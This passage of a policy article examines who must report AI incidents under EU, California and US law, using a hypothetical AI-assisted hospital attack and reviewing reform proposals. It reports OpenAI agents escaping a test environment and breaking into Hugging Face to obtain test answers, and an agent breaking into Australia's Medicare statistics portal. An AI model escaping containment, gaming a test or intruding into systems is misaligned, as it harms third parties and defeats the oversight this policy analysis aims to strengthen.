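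An integrator can report an incident voluntarily in California, where the state must offer a reporting channel to the public as well as to developers. According to CounselStack's copy of the law, the report includes the date, a brief description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model.

### Duties that apply to the service itself

The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, adopted in 2022, can bind a reseller directly. It covers cloud services and many other businesses, including hospitals and energy companies. Article 23 requires a covered company to send the national authorities an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification.

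NIS2 mainly covers the security of a company's own systems. A cloud provider has to report an attack that shuts down its platform, but it may have nothing to report if a paying customer uses a model on the platform to attack someone else, because its own service worked normally. An integrator that sells online software may also count as a cloud provider, in which case the same limit applies.

Section 2258A of the US federal criminal code requires online service providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible after they gain actual knowledge of it. The duty can apply to a developer, a cloud platform and an integrator that runs a chatbot, regardless of who trained the model. The law does not require them to search for the material, but a company that finds it cannot leave the report to another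 company in the chain. Microsoft's announcement about Storm-2139 mentions celebrities but does not say that any of the images showed children.

### Incidents in which the developer had the records

Several incidents in 2026 happened during developers' own work or tests, with no reseller involved. Even then, it was often unclear whether the developer had to report them.

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI said its agents were responsible. California officials said the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

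OpenAI reported the incident to the EU's AI Office, which judged the report insufficient, according to Fischer and Presta. They point out that the incident arguably falls outside the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, since it caused no death, injury, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. However, the Commission's non-binding guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider the incident reportable but say future ones may not be.

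OpenAI did not formally report another incident, known as RubyGems. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

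Developers have also been slow to tell the people affected. After one of OpenAI's agents broke into the statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, OpenAI took a month to inform the government, and did so by writing to an inbox for general enquiries. It later apologised and said it should have shared its early findings before finishing its investigation. An integrator that finds misuse of someone else's model has even more reason to wait, because it may not know whether the model, its own software or a customer was at fault.

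### A hypothetical attack on a hospital

Suppose a German software firm sells a coding assistant built on an American developer's model. The firm buys access through a cloud platform that runs the model and does not show prompts to the developer. Azure handles OpenAI's models this way. On 1 March, a criminal opens an account under a false name and starts using the assistant to break into a Belgian hospital's network.

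The hospital discovers on 10 March that someone has copied patient records and locked its files. On 13 March an engineer at the software firm reads about the attack, searches the firm's logs and finds the hospital's server names in one customer's prompts.

The table shows what each organisation knows on 13 March and its probable legal duties. The assistant is not a high-risk system, and nobody has broken into the software firm or the cloud platform.

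| Organisation | What it knows | Whom it must tell | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Its files are locked and its records copied, but not that the attacker used AI | Cybersecurity and data protection authorities | Early warning by 11 March, fuller notifications by 13 March |
| Software firm | Which account sent the prompts, and what they said | Probably nobody | No deadline |
| Cloud platform | Perhaps that some of the firm's traffic looked suspicious | Probably nobody | No deadline |
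| Model developer | Nothing | The EU's AI Office | Five days after it learns that its model was involved |

The hospital must report soonest but can't tell the authorities about the model. The software firm has the best evidence but probably has no duty to share it. The firm's contracts might require it to warn the cloud platform or the developer, but the AI Office has no right to a report under those contracts.

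If the firm tells the developer on 13 March, the developer has until 18 March to send its first report. If the outage also led to a patient's death, the five-day limit for the breach would still expire before the ten-day limit for the death.

If the firm says nothing, the developer's five-day reporting period does not start. Suppose a journalist traces the attack to the coding assistant and names the model on 20 May. The developer then has until 25 May, 76 days after the hospital discovered the attack. If the cloud platform keeps prompts for 30 days, it will have deleted the last ones from the attack by about 9 April, so the developer could meet its deadline with a report that leaves out the prompts and most of the explanation. If no journalist makes the connection, the period never starts, and the developer breaks no rule by not reporting.

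The firm has several reasons to keep quiet. The hospital might sue it, its own customers might object to an employee reading their prompts, and the developer might suspend its access, as OpenAI did with FoloToy. Closing the criminal's account would stop the immediate misuse with much less risk to the firm than reporting it. But the criminal could then open an account with another product built on the same model, and the developer would not know to look for the pattern.

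The cloud platform's monitoring might also have flagged the traffic and prompted an email to the software firm, its customer. The platform could tell the developer that an attack had taken place without handing over any prompts, but none of the rules above requires it to.

The developer would have a better chance of detecting the attack if it ran the service itself, as Anthropic does with Claude on Microsoft Foundry. That advantage is smaller when the customer keeps the logs and receives the alerts, as under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

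The outcome would also change if the integrator's product were high-risk, such as a system that helps control a power grid. Once the postponed rules apply, the integrator would have to report a serious and irreversible disruption within two days. The seller of a general coding assistant would not have this duty, even if the assistant helped someone attack the same grid, because it is not a high-risk system.

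### Proposals for shared reporting

GovAI, a research organisation, recommends requiring developers to report near misses as well as actual harm, with independent investigations of the most serious cases. It also wants lawmakers to specify what data developers must preserve, and to require more reliable ways of tracing what an AI agent did. In the hospital example, a preservation rule limited to developers would not cover the prompts, because the software firm and the cloud platform hold them.

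The largest developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have an agreement to share information about flaws that could compromise safety, unauthorised access to frontier models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm (Future of Life Institute, 2025). A case like Storm-2139 might count as unauthorised access. It is unclear how much the companies use the agreement, and a small integrator outside it would have to find its own contact at the developer.

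*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, a 2025 paper on national security, goes further and calls for a legal requirement to report incidents once AI systems are in use. It argues that governments should treat frontier AI development as "security-critical", along with civilian nuclear power, aviation and some life sciences research.

One objection is that authorities would receive many reports of the same event. If every organisation in the hospital example had to report, the attack would produce at least five reports, since the hospital already reports to two authorities. For high-risk systems, the AI Act partly addresses this by limiting Article 73 reports to breaches of fundamental rights for some companies with equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. A common form and a shared case number would also help. The reports would only partly overlap, because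 the hospital knows about the damage and the software firm knows about the prompts.

Reporting also adds work when people are busiest. Arnold and Llerena suggest that where a detailed report would get in the way of stopping the harm, the law could require a simple notice first and the details later. They also think less urgent incidents could go into periodic reports.

Confidentiality is a harder problem for intermediaries than for developers, because intermediaries' logs contain other companies' secrets. A programmer may have pasted a client's source code into the coding assistant, and a lawyer using a similar product may have entered privileged documents. A first notice could omit this material and give the date, the model, the type of harm and a contact person. An authority could ask for the relevant prompts later under the usual legal protections.

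Arnold and Llerena want clear confidentiality rules, but they criticise state laws that prevent agencies from sharing what they learn from developers' assessments of their internal AI use. Other companies can't protect themselves against an attack they never hear about. An agency could publish the method of an attack without naming the integrator or its customers, although keeping the integrator anonymous would be difficult if only one company sold that kind of product.

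Companies also fear that a report will give victims evidence for a lawsuit. Under the EU's code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this would not stop the hospital from suing the software firm. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes "safe harbors", which limit a company's legal liability for what it discloses. It also suggests developers could pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they take part in good faith. GovAI recommends testing safe harbors in a pilot.

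A broad safe harbor could protect a company whose carelessness caused the harm and leave the hospital to pay for it. A narrower version could reduce a regulator's fine for a company that reports promptly and honestly, without removing the hospital's right to compensation. The software firm would have less reason to hide the incident from the authorities, though it would still have to worry about the lawsuit.

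Lawmakers could also require an intermediary to notify the developer, or the AI Office directly, within a few days of finding serious misuse. With a three-day limit, the software firm would have had to notify the developer by 16 March, and the developer's report would have been due by 21 March instead of 25 May, when much of the evidence would still have existed. But a limit that starts only when the firm finds the misuse gives it a reason not to look. The law would therefore also need to require intermediaries to do some basic monitoring and keep logs long enough for someone to check them, although many customers chose zero data retention to avoid having their logs kept.
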